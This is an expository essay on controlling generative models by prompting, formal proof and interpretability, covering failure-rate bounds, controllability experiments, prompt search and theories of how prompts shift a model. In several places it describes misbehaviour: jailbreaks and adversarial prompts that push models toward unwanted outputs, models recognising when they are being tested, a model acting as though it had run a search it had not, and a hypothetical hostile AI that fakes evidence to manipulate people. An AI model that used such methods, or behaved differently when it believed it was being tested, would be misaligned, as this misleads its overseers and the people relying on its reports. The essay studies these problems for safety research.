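# Controlling generative models by prompting, by formal specification and by interpretability

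## Three ways to control a generative model, and what counts as a guarantee

A generative model is a trained neural network that produces text, images or code from an input, usually by sampling from a probability distribution. Its developers do not write the rules by which it answers, so they need other ways to control it. They can word the input carefully and check the output. They can state in a precise logical language what a program or system must do, and prove that it does so. Or they can study the numbers inside the network and alter them. These approaches give very different kinds of assurance, which people often confuse.

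### From prompt to output

A prompt is the text that a model receives as input, including any standing instructions from its operator (the system prompt). Software splits this text into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. As Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) explain in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a language model then calculates how probable each token is as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole output y of T tokens after a prompt x is therefore a product:

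P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

The next token is usually drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Lyon" 0.001 after a question about the capital of France, about one answer in a thousand will begin with "Lyon". The network's last step turns raw scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum. An exponential is never zero, so every possible output has some chance of appearing unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens.

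That chance can matter in practice. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of its sampled outputs that show a given behaviour. For requests about dangerous substances, they found many prompts whose elicitation probability was above zero but below 1%, including some that the model mostly refused. A single refusal is only one sample, so it gives almost no information about the elicitation probability.

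### Wording, proving and looking inside

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) define prompting as interacting with a language model in natural language and observing its behaviour. For control, observing the output matters as much as wording the prompt. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a finished output, such as unit tests that run generated code on a few known cases, a classifier, a second model, a person, or a program that checks proofs. The operator can discard what the checker rejects and sample again. In the commercial products that Ji and colleagues describe, one filter screens prompts before they reach the model and another screens answers before users see them. Both filters make mistakes, and users can get round restrictions with specially worded prompts (jailbreaks). A wrong or harmful output that the checker lets through is a false acceptance,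 and the rate of false acceptances limits how reliable the whole arrangement can be.

A formal specification states what must be true of every output, whereas a checker judges one output at a time. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that for every finite list of numbers, the result is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. A verifier is a tool that proves or refutes that the program meets this specification. Testing cannot prove that a program has no faults unless it is exhaustive, as Bertolino and Strigini point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*. But a proof covers only what is in the specification. If the clause about the same numbers were left out, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. There is no agreed logical formula for "polite" or "helpful", so proof applies most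 naturally to code, to measurable properties of a network and to physical or digital systems with known rules.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computation its weights carry out. The weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards; activations are the numbers the network computes from them while processing a particular input. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the numbers do not amount to an explanation and are little help in predicting the response to a new prompt. Researchers therefore look for larger units, such as features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with some recognisable property of the input, such as being in French. A circuit is a group of connected components that together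 carry out a step of the computation, such as fetching a word from earlier in the sentence.

Features rarely sit in single components, and a common tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller-purpose network that takes a list of activations a and rewrites it as a weighted sum

a ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m

where each v is a fixed direction learned in training and each f is a strength, zero or positive, that depends on the input. The list of directions is usually much longer than the list of activations. Training penalises both the error of the rewriting and the use of many non-zero strengths, so that only a few directions serve for any one input. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is strongly active and give it a name. The name is a hypothesis. Holtzman and Tan, who argue for prompting as a rival method of discovery, cite three studies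 as evidence that sparse autoencoders are unreliable.

Researchers can also control a model by overwriting its activations, or adding a vector to them, while it runs (activation steering). Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a concept was located in one part of a model, yet editing a different part still changed what the model produced about it. It also reports cases in which researchers switched off one component and the remaining ones took over its function. So even a correct account of where a computation happens may not show researchers how to stop it.

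### Four claims that sound alike

If a coding assistant has access to a company's database, a manager may want to know whether it will delete the customer records. Four different statements could answer her question.

One reproducible transcript establishes an existence claim such as "some prompt makes the assistant delete the records", while tests without failures are only weak evidence against it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why: when a behaviour is rare, a model capable of it is almost as likely to produce a test without failures as a model that is not. Existence claims can also be about successes, and people are then tempted to generalise from them. Holtzman and Tan recall the impressive abilities that researchers found by prompting an early version of GPT-4. Later prompting studies showed that some of these did not generalise as hoped.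 For example, the model could decode a simple shift cipher but had trouble encoding it.

A statistical guarantee bounds how often a model does something on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. For example, the claim "the assistant deletes the records in fewer than one session in 10,000" is meaningful only if it specifies which sessions it covers. The guarantee can hold even if one particular prompt triggers deletion every time.

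A proof that *no prompt in a stated set makes the assistant delete the records* gives a worst-case guarantee. The proof must hold for every prompt in the set and, because outputs are sampled, for every output the model could sample. A single counterexample disproves the claim. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the set. A proof for all three-token prompts would be a worst-case guarantee, but it would be of no use to the manager.

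*Nothing the assistant does loses the data, provided its surroundings behave as described.* Proving this requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. If a backup runs every night, a deletion command may do no lasting harm, but if the backup has been broken since March, the same command can lose data permanently. So even with a valid proof, the company can lose data if the world model describes the backup incorrectly.

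### What a clean run of tests shows

Most evidence about deployed models is of the statistical kind, and its simplest form is a run of tests with no failures. Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large p such a run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so one can rule out the values of p for which its probability is below 5%. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

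p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on drug safety, recommends it for trials in which no patient had the adverse effect in question, and also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for that effect.

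With 10,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound is 0.03%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but these tests can't establish whether it is. The 95% confidence level means that someone who uses this method repeatedly will state a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty. Kaur's figures show how easily a model can pass every trial by luck when failures are rare. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 uses will pass 10,000 independent trials 36.8% of the time. It will pass 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, 94.9% of the time.

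Doubling the sample halves the rule-of-three bound. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 700,000 conversations from the use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%. Their own threshold is 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only after ten appearances and allowed for up to ten such types at once. Their figure is more realistic because it accounts for failures the checker might miss. If a checker misses half of all failures, the rule-of-three bound on the true rate doubles.

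Testing usually reveals failures, which developers fix or plan around before asking what other failures remain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a type of failure not seen before. Unlike an estimate designed for a fixed number of tests, the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever she decides to stop. In its basic form, it requires test inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the same one that inputs will come from in later use.

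### How the bound lapses

That last condition matters most. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it later receives. Kaur argues that if every failure falls in one region of inputs that the tests almost never enter and real users enter almost all the time, the tests find no failures even though the failure rate in use is close to 100%. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, 3/n does not bound the failure rate outside the test.

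How bad the shift is in practice has to be measured. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the real queries came from ordinary use, while the test sets imitate attackers. Williams and colleagues instead replayed real conversations with one model through its successor to predict how often the successor would misbehave. The method is meant for use before a release, but they completed the forecasts they scored only afterwards. They made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and those for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at its real rates. The predicted rates mostly fell within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was in predicting how often it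 would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service, and far less from changes in what users wrote. Those differences also count as a shift, because an "input" in the sense of the bound includes the tools, files and settings around the prompt. When they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Such modest shifts made the estimates less accurate but still useful, although strictly speaking the guarantee no longer held in any of these cases.

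A test can also differ from real use by looking like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own runs, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The transcripts therefore contain cues that distinguish tests from real use. If a model's behaviour depends on those cues, the tests sample different behaviour from what users will get.

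Violations of independence are harder to notice. Test authors write many variants of the same few templates, and the results within each family of variants are correlated. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, a standard correction that Kaur applies divides the number of trials by 3.4. As a rough guide, 10,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.1%.

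The bound does not apply to someone who searches for failures, because it limits an average over random inputs and an attacker does not pick at random. A rate of 0.03% could mean that three prompts in 10,000 fail every time, and whoever finds one of them can use it repeatedly. The bound is also of little use for expert testing. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor identically distributed. For n = 1, the formula gives a bound of 95%. Her search can still be stronger evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if it usually succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against safe ones, but judging this requires both success rates, which almost no laboratory publishes. Jones and colleagues offer partial help by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small sample. They used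 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. These results cover only attackers who do not adapt and who draw prompts from the same distribution as the test.

### Why nobody can test every prompt

There are too many possible inputs to settle the matter by trying them all. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L prompts of length L. If V is roughly 50,000, there are 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens, 125 trillion of three, and about 10⁹⁴ of twenty, which is the length of a short sentence. A machine that ran a trillion prompts a second for the age of the universe would get through fewer than 10³⁰. Excluding gibberish would still leave too many, since with only ten sensible choices at each position, a prompt of a hundred tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ versions. It might also exclude real attacks, because some of the published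 ones Kaur lists use encoded text. Each prompt would also need to be sampled many times.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a proof, because a proof covers a whole set of cases at once, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying any numbers. A proof requires a precise statement of the property and the set, and usually a system small enough to reason about.

Anyone who claims control over a generative model therefore has to specify what is guaranteed, for which inputs, under what assumptions, and for how large a system. The 10,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. This holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, assuming that the trials were independent and the checker missed no failures. The model can be any size, because testing doesn't require examining its internals.

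## Asking a model for a set level of formality, turn after turn

The 10,000 trials without a failure bound how often a model does something unwanted. Someone who wants a particular result needs to know whether any wording will get it from the model, and whether that wording will still work if the conversation starts differently. This is a question of controllability, a concept from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs steer a system. A car cannot move sideways, but a driver can put it anywhere in an empty car park by going back and forth, so its position is controllable.

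Several groups have applied the idea to language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which covers choosing prompts as well as changing a model's parameters and activations. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in the Apple paper *GenCtrl*, turned the definitions into a procedure that needs only conversations with the model, not access to its weights. In their main experiment, they ask for a short text with a set formality, such as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They score the answer, tell the model how far off it was, and let it try again, for at most five turns.

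### A conversation as a control system

At each turn t the system has a state x_t. The state x₀ is the starting context, which is text already present before the request, such as a greeting. Each later state is the model's latest output. The user's message is the input u_t, and U is the set of messages that the analysis allows. The model maps everything so far to the next output:

x_t = φ(x₀, …, x_(t−1); u₀, …, u_(t−1))

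A readout h reduces this output to the quantity of interest, y_t = h(x_t). For text length, h counts characters. For formality, h is a second neural network that scores the text, so "formality" here means whatever that network measures.

The reachable set contains every value that some permitted sequence of messages brings about from a given starting context:

R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some u₀, …, u_(t−1) in U give y_t = y}

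A system is controllable on a set of values if every starting context can reach all of them.

These definitions need two adjustments before anyone can test them. First, formality is a continuous score, and there may be no text that scores exactly 0.333…, so Cheng and colleagues allow a tolerance γ and divide the scale into N bins. Second, a model that samples its words gives every possible output some chance of appearing. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to define controllability for language models, argues that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, although with small probability. In that sense, almost everything counts as reachable. Cheng and colleagues therefore ignore every bin whose probability is below a threshold p when the experimenter draws the user's messages at random from a chosen distribution.

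### How many conversations it takes

As with a run of tests without failures, m independent conversations all miss a bin of probability p or more with probability at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing one or more of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. If this is to stay below δ, the number of conversations must satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

For 10 bins, p = 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this first theorem requires 528 conversations per starting context. For a single bin the formula gives 299, which is the 3/n bound again. These numbers don't depend on the model's size or design. Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on one of their models with p = 0.05, using 10,000 answers as a stand-in for the truth. They found that about 40 samples would have been enough, fewer than the 104 the theorem requires.

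Therefore, if no sampled message lands in a bin, we can be 95% confident that random messages land there with probability less than p. A message outside the sample may still reach it.

The second theorem deals with the starting contexts. Let μ(b) be the share of starting contexts from which bin b is reachable, again ignoring probabilities below p. The α-controllable set contains the bins that nearly all contexts reach:

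C^α = {b : μ(b) ≥ 1 − α}

With α = 0.1, a bin belongs to the set if at least nine contexts in ten can reach it. To estimate the set, the experimenter draws k contexts at random, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. The theorem requires

k ≥ log(ε·δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error from bins wrongly included in the estimate, each weighted by its μ, and δ_C is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. For α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, this gives 57 contexts. That is enough because a bin that fewer than 90% of contexts can reach appears in all 57 reachable sets with probability below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.25%.

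The 57 reachable sets are themselves estimates, and each may be wrong. If δ_R is the permitted chance of error for one context, the theorem's overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k. With k = 57 and both δ_C and δ_R set to 0.05, this is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%, so δ_R has to be much smaller. Lowering it to 0.0001 raises the overall confidence to about 94.5%, but requires 1,146 conversations per context, or about 65,000 in all. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues chose a coarser threshold, p = 0.05, and used software to look for the split between δ_C and δ_R that needed the fewest conversations. The formality test used 61 contexts with 204 conversations each, or 12,444 in total.

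The procedure is much better at confirming control than at ruling it out. A bin that is reachable from 95% of contexts and impossible from the rest belongs to the α-controllable set for α = 0.1, yet with 57 random contexts the procedure would keep it only about 5% of the time. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate never omits a bin it should contain, but this seems right only for bins that are reachable from every context. A bin may therefore be labeled "not controllable" because it was unreachable from a few contexts, even though it is reachable from most.

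### Three small models and a formality score

The experiment used three instruction-following models with three to four billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. Another language model wrote the conversation openers used as starting contexts. The openers had nothing to do with formality, so the models did not have to handle the harder case of earlier text that conflicts with the request. The software always picked the most probable next token, so the only randomness came from the opener and the requested number, which was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With p = 0.05, a level of formality therefore counts as reachable if at least one requested number in twenty leads to it.

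The first message contained only the request in one version of the test, while in the other, five examples preceded the request, ranging from "hey man how's it goin" at 0% formal to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" at 100%. After each miss, the model received an automatic reply with the requested score, the score its text received, and whether the text was too formal or too informal.

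Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole formality scale within five turns, although the part they could reach grew over those turns. All three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole scale by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B reached 57% of it. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale after one turn with examples than after five turns of corrections without them, but SmolLM3-3B covered more after the five turns of corrections.

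The answers often overshot the target instead of settling on it, even though the model receives the exact size of its error at every turn. For the two better models, this was more visible with examples than without. The sample conversations with Qwen3-4B suggest a possible reason, which is that the model tended to take the example closest to the requested level and change a few words at a time. When the request was for 25.65%, it first produced "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%, and after one correction a complaint about rain that scored 25.24%. When the request was for 96.31%, it began at 99.72%. It then told the reader to proceed to the designated location "at once", "immediately", "without delay" and finally "at once" again, and the score never fell below 99.6%. These misses are well inside the tolerance of 0.1, but four corrections brought the text hardly any closer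 to the target. Three conversations are too few to show how common this is.

Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that some input can produce the requested levels of formality, including both ends of the scale. The gaps they found in the reachable sets therefore come from this way of prompting, and another prompt might fill them.

They then ran the test without examples on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The share of the formality scale that the models could reach kept growing with size. Accuracy improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off, and at 14 billion parameters the text still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. If the request and the result were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average error would be 0.33. If a program ignored the request and always wrote at 0.5, it would be 0.25. The model's scores did rise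 and fall with the request, but that would be little help to a user who needed a particular level.

Asking for a number may cause some of the difficulty. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its targets in words, from general ones such as "show high enthusiasm" to specific ones such as including the word "hooray". A second model graded the answers from 0 to 4 on meeting the target, following the instruction and fluency. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompting had a combined score of roughly 3 and did about as well on specific targets as on general ones. This doesn't contradict the formality result, because the measure is different. But a model can recognise the word "hooray", while its training may not have taught it what text a particular scoring network will rate at 0.2565.

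### Reaching a value and getting what one asked for

Given five examples, Qwen3-4B could reach every level of formality, and its text usually came out near the level requested, with a median error of 0.09. Cheng and colleagues call the second property calibration, and a model that has one of these properties may lack the other.

A model may be able to produce every level of an attribute without producing the level requested. When asked for images with a given colour saturation, two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the full range from grey to vivid, but the correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation delivered was below 0.1. If a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, reachability still has some use, because a user can record which request led to which result and look up the right one later. It doesn't help a user who simply types the number she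 wants.

Counting objects is a milder case. Each prompt specified a white background and between 0 and 20 objects of one kind, drawn from 80 kinds, and an object detector counted the objects in the image. The best model, FLUX-s, generally produced more objects when the prompt specified more, with a correlation above 0.9 between request and result, but its median error was 3.52 objects. The results also varied a good deal with the kind of object. For positions, the prompt specified a corner or the centre of the image, but the models mostly put the object in the centre regardless. FLUX-s reached every position and was more accurate than the others, though still far from perfect.

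When asked only for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind, but it failed the test of controllability because the result depended on how the conversation had begun. Averaging over conversations hides this kind of failure. Results on one task also seemed to be a poor guide to results on another. Qwen3-4B was perfect on both measures in the even-or-odd task, but it reached only 7% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, where it tended to repeat stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Gemma3-4B failed to reach the full range on even and odd numbers but reached 61% on word length.

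### Searching for the prompt

All these reachable sets come from random draws within a fixed template. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) had earlier studied, in *What's the Magic Word?*, what becomes reachable when a computer searches for the best prompt. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They built prompts of up to three tokens greedily, and for longer ones they used an algorithm that selects which tokens to swap based on the model's gradients.

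For 5,000 passages, the search made the token that came next in the text the most probable one over 97% of the time in all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). When the target was any of the 75 tokens that the model ranked most likely, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. Targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most to the least likely, were much harder, and the search succeeded for only 46% of them with Falcon-7b. Among these successes, a token's original rank had little to do with how long a prompt it needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

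An output that is unlikely under ordinary prompts can still be reachable. Random sampling could not have found these prompts, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, and very few of them may work. In Cheng and colleagues' framework, the outcome of such a prompt would fall far below any practical threshold p, so the theorem would exclude it from the reachable set. That exclusion is reasonable for ordinary users but misleading if the concern is an attacker.

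The search results concern only a single token, and making a model begin its answer with "Sure" is much easier than controlling the paragraph that follows. The percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

For an upper bound, Bhargava and colleagues turned to self-attention, the component of a language model through which the representations of different tokens exchange information. Suppose the passage is fixed and we want the layer to produce a target output Y*. Take what the layer produces from the passage alone, and split it at each position i into a part along the target and a part at right angles to it. The prompt has to cancel the second part. Its k tokens have limited size, so they can cancel only so much, and the target is unreachable if at any position

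‖Y_⊥,i‖ > k·γ_i

where γ_i depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the largest permitted size of a prompt token's representation (it is unrelated to the tolerance γ above). This is a worst-case guarantee, since it covers every prompt of k tokens within the size limit. It also shows the value of a longer prompt, as the right-hand side grows in proportion to k. But it applies to one layer and its internal numbers. A complete model stacks many such layers with other components between them, and the theorem does not show that any actual word is out of reach.

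### People steering towards outputs the model can produce

Even if a suitable prompt exists, a person still has to find it without a search algorithm. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this problem from the limits of the model itself. Let X be all conceivable outputs, S the outputs the model can produce, and h the one the user ends up with. If r measures how much she values an output and r* is the best value within a set, her loss splits into two parts:

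r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which a more capable model would narrow. The second is the steerability gap, the loss that remains because she could not guide the model to the best output it could produce. Either gap is easy to narrow at the expense of the other; a model with only one possible output, for example, is perfectly steerable but nearly useless.

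To measure steerability alone, Vafa and colleagues had a model generate an image and then asked people to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model had already produced the target, the producibility gap was zero. The study covered ten image models and 554 target images. Participants had five attempts each, and other people judged the results. The judges found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. Participants did not know the random seed used to generate each target, but letting them choose seeds made no significant difference.

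Participants improved little over their five attempts. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The best of the five was a clearer improvement, but some of that gain comes from having more tries. To estimate how much, the researchers had a language model rewrite each participant's first prompt without seeing the target or the image that prompt had produced. This blind rewriting achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of attempts, and 87% with twenty.

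Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, the judges thought the participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model had made from it. Changing the interface also helped. In a further study with 500 people and an older image model, participants wrote one prompt and then chose between variations of the image. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to tune the size of these variations, the final image was better than the first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for people who kept rewriting their prompts. The average improvement was about twice as large. So the lack of control is partly due to the text interface, and users who can't steer a model by prompting may still be able to steer it in other ways.

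### Larger models and other conversations

*GenCtrl* tested models that are small by the standards of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task*, the largest had 14 billion parameters, and the tests left out the models that many people use every day, such as GPT-5. The trend with size is only weak evidence of how those models would perform. For string length, reach and accuracy kept improving up to 14 billion parameters, though most of the gain came early. For average word length, there was a sudden jump at 4 billion, and for formality, accuracy levelled off.

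Vafa and colleagues tested larger language models, though these are now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two Gemini models and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Participants tried to make a model rewrite a news headline into a target version that the same model had written earlier. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt was better than the first only about half the time. The results suggest that users may not get what they want even from a model that writes fluently and can produce a wide range of outputs. They don't show that large models are hard to control in general, because the task was harder than everyday use: participants could not use words from the target headline unless those words also appeared in the original.

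Cheng and colleagues' guarantee would apply to a model of any size, but only to the experiment in question. They state that it does not transfer to a new distribution of inputs, a new readout or new starting contexts. The finding that Qwen3-4B can reach every level of formality holds for neutral conversation openers, one set of five examples, one wording of the request and one scoring network. If a company wanted the same assurance for replies to angry customers, it would have to rerun the thousands of conversations with angry openings. Replacing the scorer would also mean starting over, even if both scorers were designed to measure formality.

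Controlling more qualities at once also takes more conversations. Ten levels of formality combined with ten levels of optimism, for example, make 100 bins. The average bin has a probability of 1%, so p has to be well below that to include most bins. At p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, one starting context requires about 7,600 conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest using fewer, coarser bins where possible, such as "safe" and "unsafe". With only those two, the method comes close to ordinary testing for failures and shares its limits.

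## What an instruction in a prompt does, in theory and in tests

When an operator writes "never share customer data" into a system prompt, the network receives the sentence as text at the start of the input, and it changes how probable each next token is. Training may have taught the model to carry out instructions, so that the sentence works as a command. Or the sentence may work as evidence about the kind of text the model is continuing, so that the answer resembles whatever usually follows such a sentence. The two accounts often predict the same output, but they differ when the rest of the prompt suggests an output that the instruction forbids. The model should still follow the instruction if it works as a command, but if it is only evidence, stronger evidence elsewhere in the prompt can outweigh it.

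### A prompt as an observation

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues work out what follows if prompts are evidence about the world. They imagine a pure predictor, a model that only estimates what text comes next, and compare its training data to pictures from a camera. The "camera" is the process by which people write about the world, websites publish the text and a developer collects it. A prompt shows the model some of the camera's pictures, and the model estimates the next one. To do this well, it has to infer what state of the world would have produced the prompt. Suppose the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while a model whose training data included the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had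 been an earthquake.

If a model works like this, an operator can get useful work from it by describing a situation in which a capable person would have written that work. In a small demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model continued with an essay explaining that there is no single solution, which is probably what a real article with that title would contain. When the heading also described the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model announced a full solution and outlined the chapters to come, but gave no solution. The new heading had made a confident report the most likely continuation, and nobody could tell from the text whether the model could do better.

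One objection to this approach is that a prompt may not establish the condition its writer has in mind. It specifies only a piece of text, and several states of the world could have produced that text. A prompt about a brilliant textbook with glowing endorsements fits a world in which somebody wrote such a textbook, but it also fits an April Fools' joke, a novel, or a person trying to get a model to write a textbook. "You are a brilliant and careful researcher" has the same weakness, since papers by brilliant researchers rarely begin that way. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling training texts with their true dates and web addresses, so that a prompt can specify a source, and adding further observations to the prompt, such as independent reviews. They expect this to be enough to rule out jokes and fiction, but are less sure how a model will respond to text that is recognizable as a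 prompt.

They worry much more about another explanation for an impressive text, that an AI wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess most likely had two human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. In one of their trials, GPT-3.5 wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI writer had written it, though its later training as an assistant may have contributed. If a prompt asks for research far beyond the current state of the field, the most likely author may be a powerful and hostile AI that publishes research to manipulate its readers. Reading and acting on even a mediocre imitation of such an author's work could be dangerous.

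Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million to humans making the described breakthrough by ordinary means, and one in 10,000 to a hostile AI that already exists and can fake any evidence. The observations in the prompt don't count against this AI, because it could have faked them. The odds are then about 100 to 1 in favour of the AI having written the text. If the prompt instead asks for a smaller advance, which humans would make with a probability of one in a hundred, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of a human author.

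The prompt could also describe a world with fewer AIs, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But this is also only an observation, which a sufficiently capable AI could have faked. Training only on older text would help more but would make the model less useful. Hubinger and colleagues also consider accepting only machine-checkable proofs, but expect this to help little because people can't formally verify most of the outputs they want. They conclude that careful prompting can be safe up to roughly the best human level, meaning what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. Beyond that level, no human could have written the answer, so an accurate predictor will predict that an AI wrote it.

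All of this assumes a pure predictor, but developers now train their models further with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model is still a predictor, now of one particular helpful character. If the model instead pursues a goal, they saw no reason why a better prompt would stop it. One reader also questioned whether even ordinary language models infer hidden states of the world from a prompt. A co-author replied that this inference was a way of thinking about predictors and that he did not expect the network to carry it out literally.

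### How evidence adds up over a long prompt

The example with the hostile AI compares two explanations of the same text. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a comparison of this kind into a theorem about how long a prompt must be before a well-behaved model starts to misbehave. They write the probability that the model gives to a text s as a mixture:

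P(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s)

Here P₋ is a component that produces unwanted behavior, such as abuse, and P₊ is a component that produces good behavior. One can think of them as the abusive and polite parts of the training data. The weight α is the share of P₋ before any prompt, and it is tiny in a model with good safety training.

Once the model has received a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the components new weights. The odds of the unwanted component against the other become

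α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so text that is much more typical of the unwanted component shifts the whole model towards it. Suppose that we draw text from P₋ and that each further sentence raises the natural logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) by at least β on average. For small α, the logarithm of the odds after n sentences is then on average at least about

βn − log(1/α)

This starts far below zero and reaches zero, where the two components have equal weight, at

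n = log(1/α)/β

If texts of this length reach that point on average, at least one of them must reach it.

If α is one in a million and β is 1, the unwanted component dominates after 14 sentences, because the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. Its share rises sharply, from about 2% after 10 sentences to 31% after 13, 55% after 14 and 99.8% after 20. Safety training that made α a thousand times smaller would delay this by only seven sentences, because the number of sentences needed depends on the logarithm of α.

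The theorem itself requires somewhat more than equal weight. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the unwanted component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They prove that a prompt exists which brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, and that it needs no more than

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

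sentences. With ε = 0.1, the example needs 18 sentences.

Further theorems cover common defences, most of them under somewhat stronger assumptions. A protective text at the start of the prompt counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to add text roughly in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies have the same effect, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt. The operator can also generate N answers and keep the best one. Even with a perfect judge of good behaviour, this lengthens the prompt the attacker needs by only log(N)/β sentences, or about seven sentences for a thousand answers and β = 1.

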